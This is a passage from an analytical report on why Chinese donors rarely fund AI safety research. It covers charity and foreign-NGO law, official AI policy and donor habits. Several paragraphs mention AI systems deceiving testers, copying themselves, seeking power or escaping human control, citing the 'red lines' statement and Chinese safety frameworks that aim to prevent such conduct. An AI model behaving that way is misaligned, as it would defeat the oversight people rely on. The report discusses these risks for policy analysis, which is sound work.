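It is also unclear who pays for Concordia AI, although the rest of the field relies on much of its work. Besides the annual survey and the newsletter, it runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models and held a safety forum at this year's World AI Conference. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* introduces Brian Tse as Concordia's founder and chief executive.

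*AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, calls Concordia AI a consultancy, which suggests that it earns fees from clients. Those fees could cover its whole budget or supplement grants from China or abroad. The source of its funding matters because Concordia AI is the most prominent independent AI safety organisation in China. If a Chinese donor pays a large part of its budget, the claim that no independent organisation depends on Chinese donations is wrong.

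Concordia AI's figures should also be read with some caution, because it belongs to the field it measures and works with Shanghai AI Lab. It also promotes Chinese safety research, so it has an interest in showing growth. The paper count may still be right, and Concordia AI also reports that only half of the leading developers publish test results, which reflects poorly on the industry. But other researchers would have to check how it selected the papers before the figures could support precise claims.

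Foreign philanthropy pays for some meetings that include Chinese scientists. The Packard Foundation, an American charity, gave the SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute $300,000 in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $150,000 in 2026 for core support, which the organisers can probably use for ordinary running costs.

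The two grants come to about 3.2 million yuan, slightly more than one Xplorer Prize. They can still accomplish something because meetings are cheap compared with laboratories. Zhang Hongjiang heard the question about nuclear power at the first dialogue, in Oxford. In 2024 he helped Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others draw up a statement in Beijing on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving people.

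But the grants do not create research posts in China. Scientists who take part already have jobs, usually senior ones, and graduate students benefit only if a professor comes home with new ideas and has money to pursue them. Larger foreign gifts to Chinese groups would also have to comply with China's law on foreign nonprofits.

### Does state funding leave donors nothing to do?

One could argue that Chinese donors stay away because the state already pays. The argument has three premises:

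1. AI safety is a public good, so it is natural for the state to provide it.

2. The Chinese state does provide it, through universities, laboratories and standards bodies.

3. Chinese donors supplement the state, so they see no reason to pay for something that it already provides.

#### Is safety a public good?

A public good is something people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for others. Protection against an AI catastrophe fits this definition well. If a laboratory in Shanghai discovers how to stop models from deceiving their testers and publishes the method, every country can use it. A private company that funded this research would pay the whole cost but receive only a small part of the benefit, so the market will probably provide too little of it.

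Some safety work is a private good, however, because companies can charge more for agents that follow instructions and do not leak customers' data. The case for public money is strongest for research on risks that are distant or global, or that customers cannot see.

Even then, the premise does not imply that the Chinese state will pay enough. China benefits from a safer world wherever the research is done, so its government can also leave the cost to others. The premise also does not imply that donors should stay out, since an underfunded public good is one of the best reasons for philanthropy. Tencent, for example, has promised 10 billion yuan for basic science, which has the same economic features.

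#### Does the state provide it?

The state pays for some AI safety research in China. Public universities house most of the key groups, and Shanghai AI Lab produces a large share of the research. China is therefore doing some work on catastrophic risk despite the lack of donors.

But state funding leaves three gaps. It supports few long-term jobs outside universities and large laboratories. The main laboratories also develop AI models, so there is little outside scrutiny of the kind Redwood Research provided after the Hugging Face break-in. Small organisations that want to set their own agenda have no obvious source of public money. A larger state budget could support more long-term jobs, but it would not make an organisation independent of the state.

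#### Do donors avoid what the state pays for?

Donors often supplement the state by giving to the same causes. Healthcare and education receive most Chinese donations, although the government spends heavily on both, and Tencent has given money to NSFC itself. State funding does not put donors off, since universities are receiving record gifts.

If donors instead take "supplement" to mean filling gaps that the state leaves, AI safety should attract them, because it has such gaps. This motive would explain the lack of funding only if donors believed that the state already covered the subject adequately. No Chinese donor is publicly known to have given this reason, although donors seldom explain why they did not fund something.

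State funding may instead encourage donors to follow. On this view, donors have stayed away because officials had not clearly made catastrophic risk a priority, so the regulator's recent warnings about loss of control should lead to some gifts over the next few years. If state money discourages donors, more official attention should make such gifts even less likely.

#### Ideas that officials do not yet value

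Corvino calls the work of Shanghai AI Lab and the standards group impactful, but argues in ChinaTalk that government attention cannot fully replace independent organisations that develop ideas "before the state decides they matter". When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, many ideas that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction, which left researchers free to pursue strange questions without first winning over politicians or officials. In the West, a young researcher can still join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading AI company considers important.

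Open Philanthropy's early support for MIRI would have been very hard to justify under an official plan. A Chinese professor has some freedom to explore an unpopular idea, especially with a New Cornerstone award, but a graduate without a permanent post has much less.

One reply is that China does not need to repeat the early stages of AI risk research. Western donors have already paid for years of speculative work, most of which is public, and Chinese institutions can use whatever turned out to be valuable. Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests, for example, build on foreign practice. This is a cheap way to catch up, and it may be enough for known dangers, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

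It works less well for problems that depend on local conditions, such as how to inspect Chinese data centres under an international agreement or how to release open models safely when much of the country's industry relies on them. Foreign researchers may not study these questions closely, or may lack the access to do so. A Chinese university could take them up today if officials were interested. Otherwise, a researcher would need a salary from another source for long enough to show that the question was worth answering.

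## Whether law and politics explain the absence

The legal explanation for the missing donors rests on three facts: Chinese charities must register and accept official supervision, the state favours causes it has already approved, and it restricts foreign money. Corvino argues in ChinaTalk that these rules make independent organisations difficult to fund even if the money exists. His claim is milder than the strongest version of the argument, which is that nobody can fund an independent AI safety organisation in China.

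Both versions are about independent organisations, but a donor can also give to a university or pay for prizes. A law that prevented new institutes would not explain why no Chinese donor is publicly known to have paid for an alignment centre at Tsinghua. The rules for each kind of gift therefore need to be checked separately.

### What the Charity Law requires

China adopted its Charity Law in 2016, after years of corruption scandals and inconsistent regulation. According to ChinaTalk, the government wanted more private money for education, health and poverty relief, but did not want charities to become an independent source of political organisation.

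The current *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) lists the development of education, science, culture and health among charitable activities, so a charity can support alignment research without special permission for the subject. The law does not mention policy research, but it also allows "other public interest activities".

To register, a charity applies to the civil affairs department of the local or central government. The department normally has 30 days to decide and must explain a refusal in writing. The applicant needs a charter, premises, sufficient assets and suitable people in charge. Once registered, the charity must report every year on the donations it received, how it used them, what it paid its staff and any cooperation with overseas organisations.

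A new charity can ask specific donors for money straight away, but it must wait a year before it can apply for permission to raise money from the general public. The wait would hardly matter to an institute with one rich backer.

Supervision is a more serious constraint. Civil affairs officials can inspect a charity they suspect of breaking the law, copy its documents and, with the local government's approval, examine its bank accounts. They must revoke the registration of a charity that funds activities endangering national security or the public interest. "National security" and "the public interest" are broad enough terms to worry a group whose research might embarrass a leading Chinese AI company.

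A new nonprofit usually also needs a sponsoring agency, because China has traditionally required two supervisors for each nonprofit, the civil affairs department that registers it and a government body that works in the same field. ICNL's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024) describes finding a willing sponsor as by far the hardest part of registration, because the agency has to take responsibility for the nonprofit and because nonprofits with government ties have already claimed many of the suitable agencies.

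The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law estimates that between one-third and two-thirds of Chinese grassroots groups cannot register as nonprofits, so they register as businesses or work unregistered. Businesses do not have to file the annual reports required of charities, which may be one reason small Chinese organisations are so hard to study.

The sponsorship rule may not last. A draft regulation from 2018 would let science and technology organisations, charities and two other kinds of group register without a sponsor. An AI safety institute could plausibly qualify. However, the State Council was still reviewing the draft in December 2024.

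China has a large nonprofit sector despite the rules. It had about 891,000 registered nonprofits at the end of 2022, including 9,319 foundations, according to ICNL. Many have close ties to the government, so the total greatly overstates the number of independent groups. Groups that work on education, health or the environment register more easily than those that work on labour rights or public advocacy. Technical alignment research looks more like science, while a campaign to slow AI development would look more like advocacy.

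### When Party leadership entered the law

Corvino quotes Article 4 of the Charity Law, which states that "charity work shall be conducted under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". He presents the sentence as part of the 2016 law, but EconoTimes dates it to a 2023 amendment.

The *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2023) added the sentence about Party leadership to Article 4, as EconoTimes says, and the change took effect on 5 September 2024. The original article, in China Development Brief's *The Charity Law*, requires charitable activities to be lawful, voluntary, honest and nonprofit, and forbids them to endanger national security, but does not mention the Party. ICNL also attributes the sentence to the amendment but places it in Article 5, apparently by mistake.

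Western donors made their formative gifts to AI safety between 2015 and 2019. No Chinese donor is known to have done anything similar in those years, but the Charity Law's sentence about the Party cannot have deterred anyone then because it did not yet exist.

The Party already had other ways to influence nonprofits. A 2016 notice directed civil affairs departments to encourage new organisations to set up Party groups, and ICNL reports that all charities are, in principle, required to have one. The amendment therefore made an existing policy more explicit. An official opinion on the draft, reproduced by NPC Observer (2024), states that putting Party leadership into law would help make charities serve the wider goals of the Party and the state.

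ICNL notes that the amendment does not specify what following the Party's leadership involves. The requirement probably changes little for a donor to a public university, because the university is already under Party leadership. It could matter more to an institute that wants to choose its own research questions, because an official who disliked its agenda could now cite the amendment.

### Restrictions on foreign money

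China also adopted a law on foreign nonprofits in April 2016, which took effect in January 2017. NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities* records that the Ministry of Public Security drafted it, which suggests that the government was concerned about security. The State Council submitted the bill, and the legislature's standing committee passed it by 147 votes to one.

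The Overseas NGO Law covers foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong and Macau. A Hong Kong businessman who gives through his own foundation there would therefore face the same rules as an American. An overseas nonprofit has two legal ways to work on the mainland:

1. It can register an office. It first needs approval from a Chinese sponsoring body and then from the police, who have 60 days to decide. The office must submit its plans and spending to the sponsor for approval every year, followed by an audited report.

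2. It can run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. The partner obtains any official approval it needs and files the details with the police at least 15 days in advance. All the money must pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project. The activity can last up to a year before the partner has to file again.

The police can question staff, enter offices, copy documents and examine the bank accounts of anyone connected with a suspected violation. They can also detain people for up to ten days in serious cases of unauthorised funding. This applies to Chinese people who knowingly accept the money as well as to the foreigners who send it.

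Under the law, a foreign foundation's partner must be a state body, an official "people's organisation", a public institution or a registered nonprofit. Tsinghua could be a partner because public universities count as public institutions, but an ordinary company could not. A small safety group that registers as a company because no agency will sponsor it could therefore receive a grant from a foreign foundation only if the foundation had a registered office.

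Registered nonprofits must also tell the authorities about international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations, according to ICNL. Police have reportedly applied the Overseas NGO Law to foreign money for Chinese groups' activities outside China, although it is unclear how often. A foreign grant that pays for a Chinese nonprofit's staff to attend a safety conference in London could therefore carry some legal risk.

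The law also makes it harder for foreign grantmakers to recruit Chinese donors. Overseas nonprofits may not solicit donations on the mainland, although ICNL says that their registered offices can accept donations from within China. Coefficient Giving, for example, could not open a Beijing office and ask local billionaires to contribute to a fund.

Academic cooperation is easier than foreign funding because overseas universities and research institutes that work with Chinese counterparts follow separate state rules. An earlier draft of the overseas NGO law would have covered these exchanges, but legislators exempted them, according to China Daily's *New law adopted on overseas NGOs* (2016). The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the law's national security provisions still apply. Berkeley and Tsinghua could therefore run a joint alignment project much more easily than an American foundation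 could finance an independent institute in Beijing.

#### What happened to foreign funding

Shawn Shieh, who studies Chinese nonprofits, warned in 2016 that the law could greatly harm grassroots groups that depended on foreign support (Devex, 2016). *The Chinese State and Overseas NGOs* (Shieh, 2018) describes a dramatic shift from ambiguous rules to comprehensive regulation.

Shieh later found that many Chinese nonprofits had gone from receiving 80–90% of their funding from abroad to receiving 80–90% from domestic sources, according to ChinaTalk. These percentages do not show how much money the groups lost. A group with a budget of 1 million yuan, 850,000 of it from abroad, could become 85% domestically funded with no change in its budget if Chinese donors replaced most of the foreign money. It would also become 85% domestically funded if it lost nearly all its foreign grants and received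 no new Chinese money, but its budget would then be only about 176,000 yuan.

Shieh found that some Chinese nonprofits rely mainly on domestic money, which counts against the unqualified claim that the law prevents such support. However, "domestic" covers both government money and donations, so some of the money may come from the government.

The Overseas NGO Law took effect at a particularly bad time for AI safety, just as Open Philanthropy was beginning to spend heavily on the field. Foreign foundations had helped start many Chinese groups in other fields, but by the time Western donors had large sums for AI safety, they could no longer fund an informal group in Beijing.

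Corvino thinks Beijing probably would not allow large-scale foreign funding of Chinese organisations, even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risk. Large Western grants could easily look like foreign interference. American officials have tried to limit China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese officials would have reason to be suspicious if an American foundation began paying dozens of Chinese groups to argue for caution about AI. They could then come to suspect Chinese researchers who had never taken foreign money.

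But restrictions on foreign funders do not directly explain why Chinese donors stay away. If anything, they make Chinese donors more valuable, because nobody else can easily replace them. The restrictions more plausibly discourage Chinese donors indirectly. Without early foreign grants, China has fewer established safety groups, so a Chinese billionaire who wanted to fund one would have few to choose from.

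### A donor with 50 million yuan a year

A Chinese donor who wanted to spend 50 million yuan (about $7 million) a year on alignment research could endow a university chair, pay for a new prize category, give through a university's foundation or found an institute. That sum is more than six times the annual average of Open Philanthropy's first grant to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

#### A university chair

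The Charity Law lets donors give directly to a beneficiary, so the donor would not need to set up a charity first. The chair could carry the donor's name if the university agreed and any other naming rules allowed it. A donor who gives through a charity may not choose a beneficiary with whom they have a personal or business connection, such as a relative.

The plan could fail if the university did not want the chair or could not find a suitable professor. Alignment specialists are rare, and a department might prefer someone who makes models more capable. The professor could also lose interest in the subject after a few years. One chair would not use up 50 million yuan a year, so the donor would probably end up funding a whole research centre.

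These are the usual difficulties of giving money to a university, and none of them comes from the Charity Law. Open Philanthropy avoided the main one at Berkeley by choosing a professor who already cared about the subject.

#### A new prize category

The donor could ask an existing foundation to add alignment to the fields a prize covers. At the Xplorer Prize's rate of 600,000 yuan a year, 50 million yuan would support 83 researchers for a year. The foundation would not have to register again, but it must keep to the charitable purposes in its charter and cannot move the money to another purpose without authorisation. Separate rules on science prizes may add steps.

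Tencent's New Cornerstone programme shows that large private research grants are lawful, so the law should not be the main obstacle. A shortage of candidates is a more likely obstacle, since 83 awards would average about three for each of Concordia AI's 28 key groups. Standards might drop unless the donor started with far fewer awards. The foundation's scientists might also reject the category because they consider the subject too narrow.

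#### A gift through a university foundation

A university's charitable foundation could hold the money and pay for research under a written agreement. The law lets donors ask how a charity has used their money, copy the records and demand a correction if the charity breaks the agreement. If that fails, they can complain to the authorities or go to court.

If the donation agreement described the purpose only as *rengong zhineng anquan* (AI safety or security), the university could in good faith spend the money on data protection or content moderation. The donor would do better to name subjects such as deception by AI models and loss of control.

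Donors can receive tax relief. According to China Daily's text of the later chapters, a company that donates more than it can deduct in a year can carry the excess forward for three years. This helps more with a single large gift than with steady support. Suppose a company can deduct 30 million yuan a year. If it gives 50 million once, it can deduct the other 20 million the following year. If it gives 50 million every year, it can still deduct only 30 million a year, and some of the excess eventually expires.

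The law also lets donors stay anonymous. A foundation that accepts an anonymous gift must keep a record of it, and officials can punish charities for leaking details that donors do not want published. A donor could therefore pay for alignment research at a university without the public finding out.

#### A new institute

An independent institute is much harder to set up. As a nonprofit, it would have to register, find a sponsoring agency in most cases, and have a Party group or a plan to form one. It would also have to report annually on its finances and foreign cooperation. The science ministry or a local science department might be a suitable sponsor, but officials would have to accept some responsibility for an organisation they did not control.

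The plan would fail if no agency agreed to sponsor the institute. It could also fail later if the sponsor lost patience when the institute criticised an important company. Even an institute that kept its sponsor might avoid certain questions for fear of losing it.

The donor could instead register the institute as a company, which would not need a sponsor. The Charity Law allows organisations other than charities to carry out charitable activities. But the company might not receive a charity's tax benefits, and it could not be the Chinese partner for a foreign foundation's temporary project. It would also have to convince people that it was working for the public rather than for its owner.

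Working without any registration would be riskier, because a 2021 government notice forbids public and private bodies from supporting nonprofits that have not complied with the registration rules.

A charitable trust could solve part of the problem. The donor would give the money to a trustee, who only has to file documents with the civil affairs authorities. At the end of 2023, China had 1,655 such trusts with total assets of 6.52 billion yuan, according to ICNL. A trust that spent 50 million yuan a year would be unusually large, since the average trust held about 4 million, but it would not be obviously unlawful. It would still need recipients. A trust can pay researchers at a university, but it does not give a group of researchers a legal entity to work under.

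An institute with a single donor also risks losing its funding if that donor stops paying. The Charity Law lets a recipient enforce a publicly announced pledge. A private written pledge is enforceable under that law only if it is for purposes such as poverty relief, care for vulnerable people or disaster relief, which do not include science. Other laws might help enforce a private pledge for science, but the institute would be wise to ask for a public announcement. Even then, the law can release a donor whose finances have seriously deteriorated.

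| Route | What the law requires | Where it could fail | What it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| University chair | The university's agreement, and approval of the name where rules require it | The university wants a different subject or cannot find a specialist | A professor and perhaps a centre |
| Prize category | A foundation whose charter covers the work | Too few candidates, or reluctant scientists | Awards to individuals |
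| University foundation | Accounts, annual reports and use for the agreed purpose | Vague wording lets the money go to ordinary data security | Research inside a university |
| Institute registered as a nonprofit | Registration, usually a sponsoring agency, a Party group and annual reports | No agency agrees, or the sponsor withdraws | A supervised organisation with some independence |
| Institute registered as a company | Business registration | Possible loss of tax benefits and less access to foreign grants | A more independent organisation with fewer sources of money |

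The law therefore does not block all funding. A willing donor could probably spend 50 million yuan a year on alignment through universities and prizes, although finding enough good researchers might take several years. The law mainly hinders independent organisations, though they still have some options.

The law can explain at most part of the lack of a dedicated funder, because Tencent and its scientists built a large foundation with its own programmes and reviewers. A similar foundation for AI risk would also need a sponsor, but it could win officials' support by funding only universities and state laboratories.

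The same rules apply to brain research, mathematics and AI safety, so the rules can explain why donors support some of these subjects and not others only if officials treat AI risk differently, or if donors expect officials to.

### Do officials object to the subject?

On paper, Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, traces the official position to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

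The regulator published an expanded version in September 2025 that described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and added preventing loss of control as a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Many Western alignment researchers have a very similar concern.

The most senior endorsement came in July 2026, when Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". In September, the standards committee TC260 used almost the same words in a new framework, according to Vesti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site that draws on a Newsweek report. The committee called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency plans.

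Joint guidelines from May 2026 already tell companies that build AI agents to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, which could give an independent testing group a role that officials recognise.

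A donor who wanted political cover for an alignment centre could therefore quote Xi. This is strong evidence that the subject as a whole is not taboo. But a cautious donor in 2018 would have had no such statement to cite, so politics may explain the lack of funding then better than it does now.

"Human control" can also mean different things. Vesti.bg reports that in a September article Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, put regime security first among six risks from AI. He recommended Party control of the internet and data as part of the response. Someone who thinks like Chen might welcome research that makes models obey their operators, but not research on whether a government could misuse an obedient model, even though the same laboratory could easily work on both.

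#### Hostility to calls for a slowdown

Chinese state media reacted badly in September 2026 when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, wrote that the proposal looked reasonable at first but had a hidden agenda against China's AI industry. China Daily asked whether the makers of a potential monster had found a new danger or were just worried about competitors, according to Vesti.bg.

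This is some evidence that AI risk is a sensitive subject in China. A founder who read these articles might conclude that paying people to repeat Amodei's warnings would look unpatriotic.

But Amodei had also called for a ban on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and wanted democracies to control the pace of any slowdown so that the United States could keep its lead. Chinese newspapers had an obvious reason to object to these proposals, whatever they thought about the risk of losing control of AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes their reaction to a belief that American laboratories want to keep China in second place. In his view, the articles may not reflect what Chinese leaders think about the risk.

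The political obstacles facing a Chinese group would therefore depend greatly on what it worked on. A technical project on how to stop agents from copying themselves would fit official policy well. A campaign for China to stop training its largest models would contradict the government's plan to spread AI throughout society by 2035. Research on how two countries could verify limits on AI would be somewhere in between, because it could support Chinese diplomacy but might require sensitive information about data centres.

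Official approval may still not help independent groups. If leaders regard loss of control over AI as a matter of national security, they may prefer to leave it to state laboratories and vetted experts, and outsiders may not feel comfortable working on it.

### Caution among technology founders

Many of the people who could most easily pay for AI safety research made their money in technology, and since late 2020 they have had reason to be careful about what they say in public and how they do business. Regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing that November, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. A wider campaign against large technology companies followed, including an antitrust fine for Alibaba.

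Chinese donors would have reason to avoid causes that might be controversial. If an independent institute published a report that annoyed a ministry, officials might blame the founder who paid for it. The risk would be greater for a founder whose company needed licences or regulatory approval.

But founders and their companies kept giving. Tencent's pledge to basic science and Lei Jun's gift to Wuhan University both came after the campaign began. The campaign may have encouraged large gifts to safe causes, because such gifts show that a company serves the public. Some founders would have given to science anyway, so the timing alone does not prove that they gave to please officials.

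Fear of regulators could explain why a founder would not pay for an independent group that criticises AI developers. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a named alignment programme at a public university, particularly since Xi's statement. Funding such a programme would carry little political risk and give a founder who believed AI was dangerous a respectable way to act on that belief.

Evidence from the donors would be more useful than guesses about their fears. If several founders privately said they had considered AI safety and dropped it on political advice, the political explanation would be much stronger. If most had never considered it, or did not believe in the risk, politics might have had little to do with their decisions.

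## Whether donors' own choices explain the absence

Chinese donors might choose not to fund AI risk research even if no law or official stood in their way. They may leave decisions to company managers or panels of scientists, prefer familiar causes, doubt the risk, own AI companies, or have nobody to advise them. Several of these explanations could be partly true, but they don't all apply to the same donors.

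### Companies control most of the money

The argument has three premises:

1. Companies give most of the money in Chinese philanthropy, about 77% in 2023.

2. Managers choose causes that help the company's reputation and please officials.

3. Research on catastrophic AI risk does neither.

If all three hold, most Chinese charitable money is out of reach for AI safety, whatever the managers privately think about the risk.

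The best evidence for the second premise is how quickly large donors have followed government campaigns. In October 2017 Xi Jinping pledged to win the battle against poverty. *China's Most Generous* (Cunningham and Li, 2025), a Harvard study of the country's 100 or so largest donors, shows that poverty relief overtook education as their leading cause the next year. By 2021, when Xi had declared victory, poverty relief had fallen to third place. Private companies supplied 83% of the money for poverty relief in the study's data, so the state was not simply moving its own funds.

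If companies follow official priorities this closely, Xi's recent call to keep AI under human control could eventually lead to some gifts. But the poverty campaign had a 2020 deadline, and no such campaign exists for AI risk.

Founders who spend their own money have more freedom. In 2021 Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, transferred shares worth 14.86 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) to his personal foundation. That was almost eight times what Tencent gave that year, and about 36% of the total from all the donors in the Harvard study. Individuals and families supplied 67% of the donations on Hurun's 2023 list of top givers, according to South China Morning Post's *Country Garden founder and daughter top list of Chinese philanthropists*. Hurun counts only people who pledged at least 100 million yuan, so this does not contradict the national figures, but one or two such donors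 would be enough for AI safety.

Donors may not be entirely free to choose where their personal gifts go. Since 2021 Xi has encouraged the rich to give more as part of a campaign for "common prosperity", and Cunningham and Li suggest that some large gifts of shares were strategic responses to it. A founder who gives to satisfy officials will probably choose a cause that officials recognise. Some founders have still chosen unusual causes. He Xiangjian of Midea gave 3 billion yuan to a science fund for AI and climate research, and Su Hua, a co-founder of the video app Kuaishou, gave 3.3 billion yuan to a charity that funds technology and infrastructure.

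Company control can therefore explain why corporate giving misses AI risk, but not why no founder is known to have paid for AI risk research personally. A founder could have done so without the public knowing, because the purpose of even a large gift can go undisclosed. Wang's foundation, for example, passed about a sixth of his shares to a third party for charitable purposes that it did not disclose. At the value of the original gift, those shares were worth about $375 million, ten times Redwood Research's grant. Nothing suggests that the money went to AI safety.

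### Scientists choose the winners

Many donors to Chinese science let panels of senior scientists choose whom to fund. These panels tend to favour people with strong records in established fields, and China has few alignment researchers with such records. On this account, an alignment researcher will seldom win funding, even if the donor would have been willing to pay.

China had very few alignment researchers when Tencent's New Cornerstone programme began. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous Chinese participant in AI safety forums, estimated in *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023) that fewer than 10 people in the country worked on technical alignment. This was one person's guess, and the field has grown since, but someone who started working on alignment in 2023 would still not have the five years as a doctoral supervisor that New Cornerstone required in its first call.

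The programme funds "people, not projects", so scientists who win an award could move into alignment research without a panel approving the topic. Tencent's two programmes have supported about 500 scientists, though some may have won both awards. If 1% of them switched to alignment, China would gain about five well-funded senior researchers in the field.

The rules allow award winners to switch to AI risk research, but the incentives are poor. A New Cornerstone investigator must pass an evaluation to get a second five-year award, and a mathematician who has spent the first one learning a new field might have little to show. The investigator's students would also need jobs in a field that offers few. Someone who thought the risk was urgent might accept these drawbacks, so the number of winners who switch probably depends mostly on how many believe in the risk.

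Panels can also fund alignment when a donor asks them to. Expert reviewers helped choose the 60 projects in Britain's Alignment Project. The call specified alignment, so reviewers compared alignment proposals with one another rather than with proposals in fields such as number theory. A Chinese donor could get the same result by adding a prize category. Panel selection explains how alignment loses out in existing programmes, but donors decided which fields those programmes cover.

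### Familiar causes and distrusted charities

Donors usually support causes they know and recipients they trust. AI safety is unfamiliar to most rich Chinese people and has no famous charity, so habit alone could explain why they give to other causes.

Education is the most common cause. On Hurun's China Philanthropy List 2024, 70% of the donors gave to education, 19% to public welfare and 7% to healthcare. These figures appear to count donors rather than money. In the Harvard data for 2021, education received 19% of the money, more than any other named cause. Almost half of the money had no specified purpose, probably because of Wang's very large gift. Education received about 38% of the rest.

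Many of these gifts reflect the donor's own history. Qiu Zixin, who chairs a vaccine and diagnostics company, studied chemistry at Xiamen University and gave it 260 million yuan in 2021, partly for chemistry. Cunningham and Li note that donors in a young philanthropic sector often support whatever has most affected their own lives. This favors education over alignment research, because nearly every founder has a teacher or university to thank and nobody can credit an alignment laboratory with preventing a disaster.

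Scandals have made donors more cautious. In the Guo Meimei affair of 2011, a young woman who showed off luxury goods online claimed to be connected to the Red Cross. ChinaTalk calls it one of many scandals that badly damaged confidence in major charities. Corvino still heard people say in private that corruption discouraged them from giving. China has also long ranked near the bottom of the World Giving Index, which covers donations and volunteering.

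Charities also distrust one another, according to Cunningham and Li. Large donors cope by specialising, so that their staff can learn which groups in a field are credible, or by keeping control of the money. In 2021, 42 of the donors in the study gave to a single cause, and three of the five largest gave to their own foundations.

An unknown institute that studied deception by AI models would struggle to win over donors who distrust small charities. But those donors should be comfortable giving to Tsinghua or Shanghai Jiao Tong, and universities house most of China's key safety groups. Distrust is therefore a good explanation for the lack of donor-supported independent organisations, but it does little to explain the lack of university gifts. Giving habits can also change quickly, as the rise of poverty relief showed.

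Education gifts do not necessarily exclude AI safety either. In 2021, about 30% of the education money was unrestricted or for general development, while 13% was explicitly for research. A university could spend some of the unrestricted money on alignment if its administrators chose to.

#### The example of the environment

The largest donors gave only 128 million yuan to environmental causes in 2021, or 0.31% of their giving, although the media had widely covered China's pollution. In interviews for the Harvard project, some leading philanthropists described the environment as largely the state's responsibility. Others thought an individual could do little about a problem that required collective action.

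Donors could say both things about AI risk and still fully accept that it is real, so the lack of gifts is weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems. But these attitudes have reduced environmental giving without ending it. A tenth of the 128 million yuan would pay for more than 40 one-year projects at Ant Group's rate, and no Chinese donor is known to give even that much for research on catastrophic AI risk.

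### Few donors seem to believe in the risk

People rarely pay to prevent a disaster they do not expect. In the West, effective altruism gave some rich people arguments for taking AI risk seriously and introduced them to others who did. No comparable community of donors formed in China, so perhaps few Chinese billionaires have seriously considered paying for this research.

#### Effective altruism in China

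Western organisers deliberately held back from promoting effective altruism in China. Benjamin Todd of the advice group 80,000 Hours argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018) that a bad first impression could last for years and that censorship was a further risk in China. The literal translation of "effective altruism" (有效利他主义) implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" (生存危机) was very close to the title of a computer game (生化危机).

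Todd recommended personal contact with a few experts, who could then develop a local version of the movement. That version might quote Mozi, who taught universal concern for others around 400 BC, instead of the modern philosopher Peter Singer. Todd later became more supportive of expansion, provided that native speakers led it.

According to a contributor to the forum thread *Question about contacting EAs in China*, his caution helped delay most translation efforts for many years. Some important books did appear in Chinese. In *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, gpcn mentions Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, about keeping AI under control, and *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival, but advised against trying to reach a broad audience.

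Others think better translations would not have helped much. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), Lao Mein wrote that many Chinese people regard charity as naive and a student's wish to change the world as childish. Lao Mein later called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China, but did not think AI safety had the same problem. Lao Mein's colleagues found the subject interesting and said they would consider working on it if a company paid well. One reader objected that the essay had almost no evidence, and another said they knew many young Chinese people who were trying to do good.

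*Retrospective case study of community building landscape* describes a course at NYU Shanghai that began in 2022 and avoided the movement's name in its advertising. Its author, who signs as Arghya, organised the course. Of the 12 participants in the last semester, about four pledged to donate part of their income or took a trial pledge, and one strongly considered a career in AI safety. The sample is small, and students who sign up for such a course at a Chinese-American university are hardly typical, but altruism evidently did not put them off. The group paused indefinitely after it failed to win official approval, partly because of concerns about foreign influence, and organisers kept leaving to study abroad.

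Some rich Chinese people, however, will pay for a local form of effective altruism. An anonymous group that builds effective altruism communities in China says on its Manifund fundraising page, *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, that most of its funding comes from wealthy individuals there. The group was asking for only $70,000, and it trains students and donors rather than funding AI research. A search of public donation records would probably miss the people who fund it.

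#### What founders say they fear

Unlike some American founders, Chinese AI founders do not publicly warn of human extinction. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, contrasts them with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2015 called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies have less computing power, so they expect it to be a long time before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If he is right, founders may accept that AI could become dangerous but see no hurry, and a few technical advances could change their minds.

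Some people at Chinese developers have other fears about AI. DeepSeek's chief executive talks about monopolies over computing power, the distorting influence of capital and destructive competition, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno's summary of Lavender Au's Guardian essay. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, worries that a few technology firms will keep the best AI for a tiny minority. In a post that Irene Zhang translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he says that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

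A donor who agreed with Liu would probably sooner fund open models or free computing than alignment. Concern about AI can therefore grow in China without leading donors to fund research on catastrophic risk.

Founders' public silence is also weak evidence of what they believe, since they have political and commercial reasons to avoid alarming statements. At least one well-connected investor, Zhang Hongjiang, shares the Western concern about AI risk.

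#### What surveys can show

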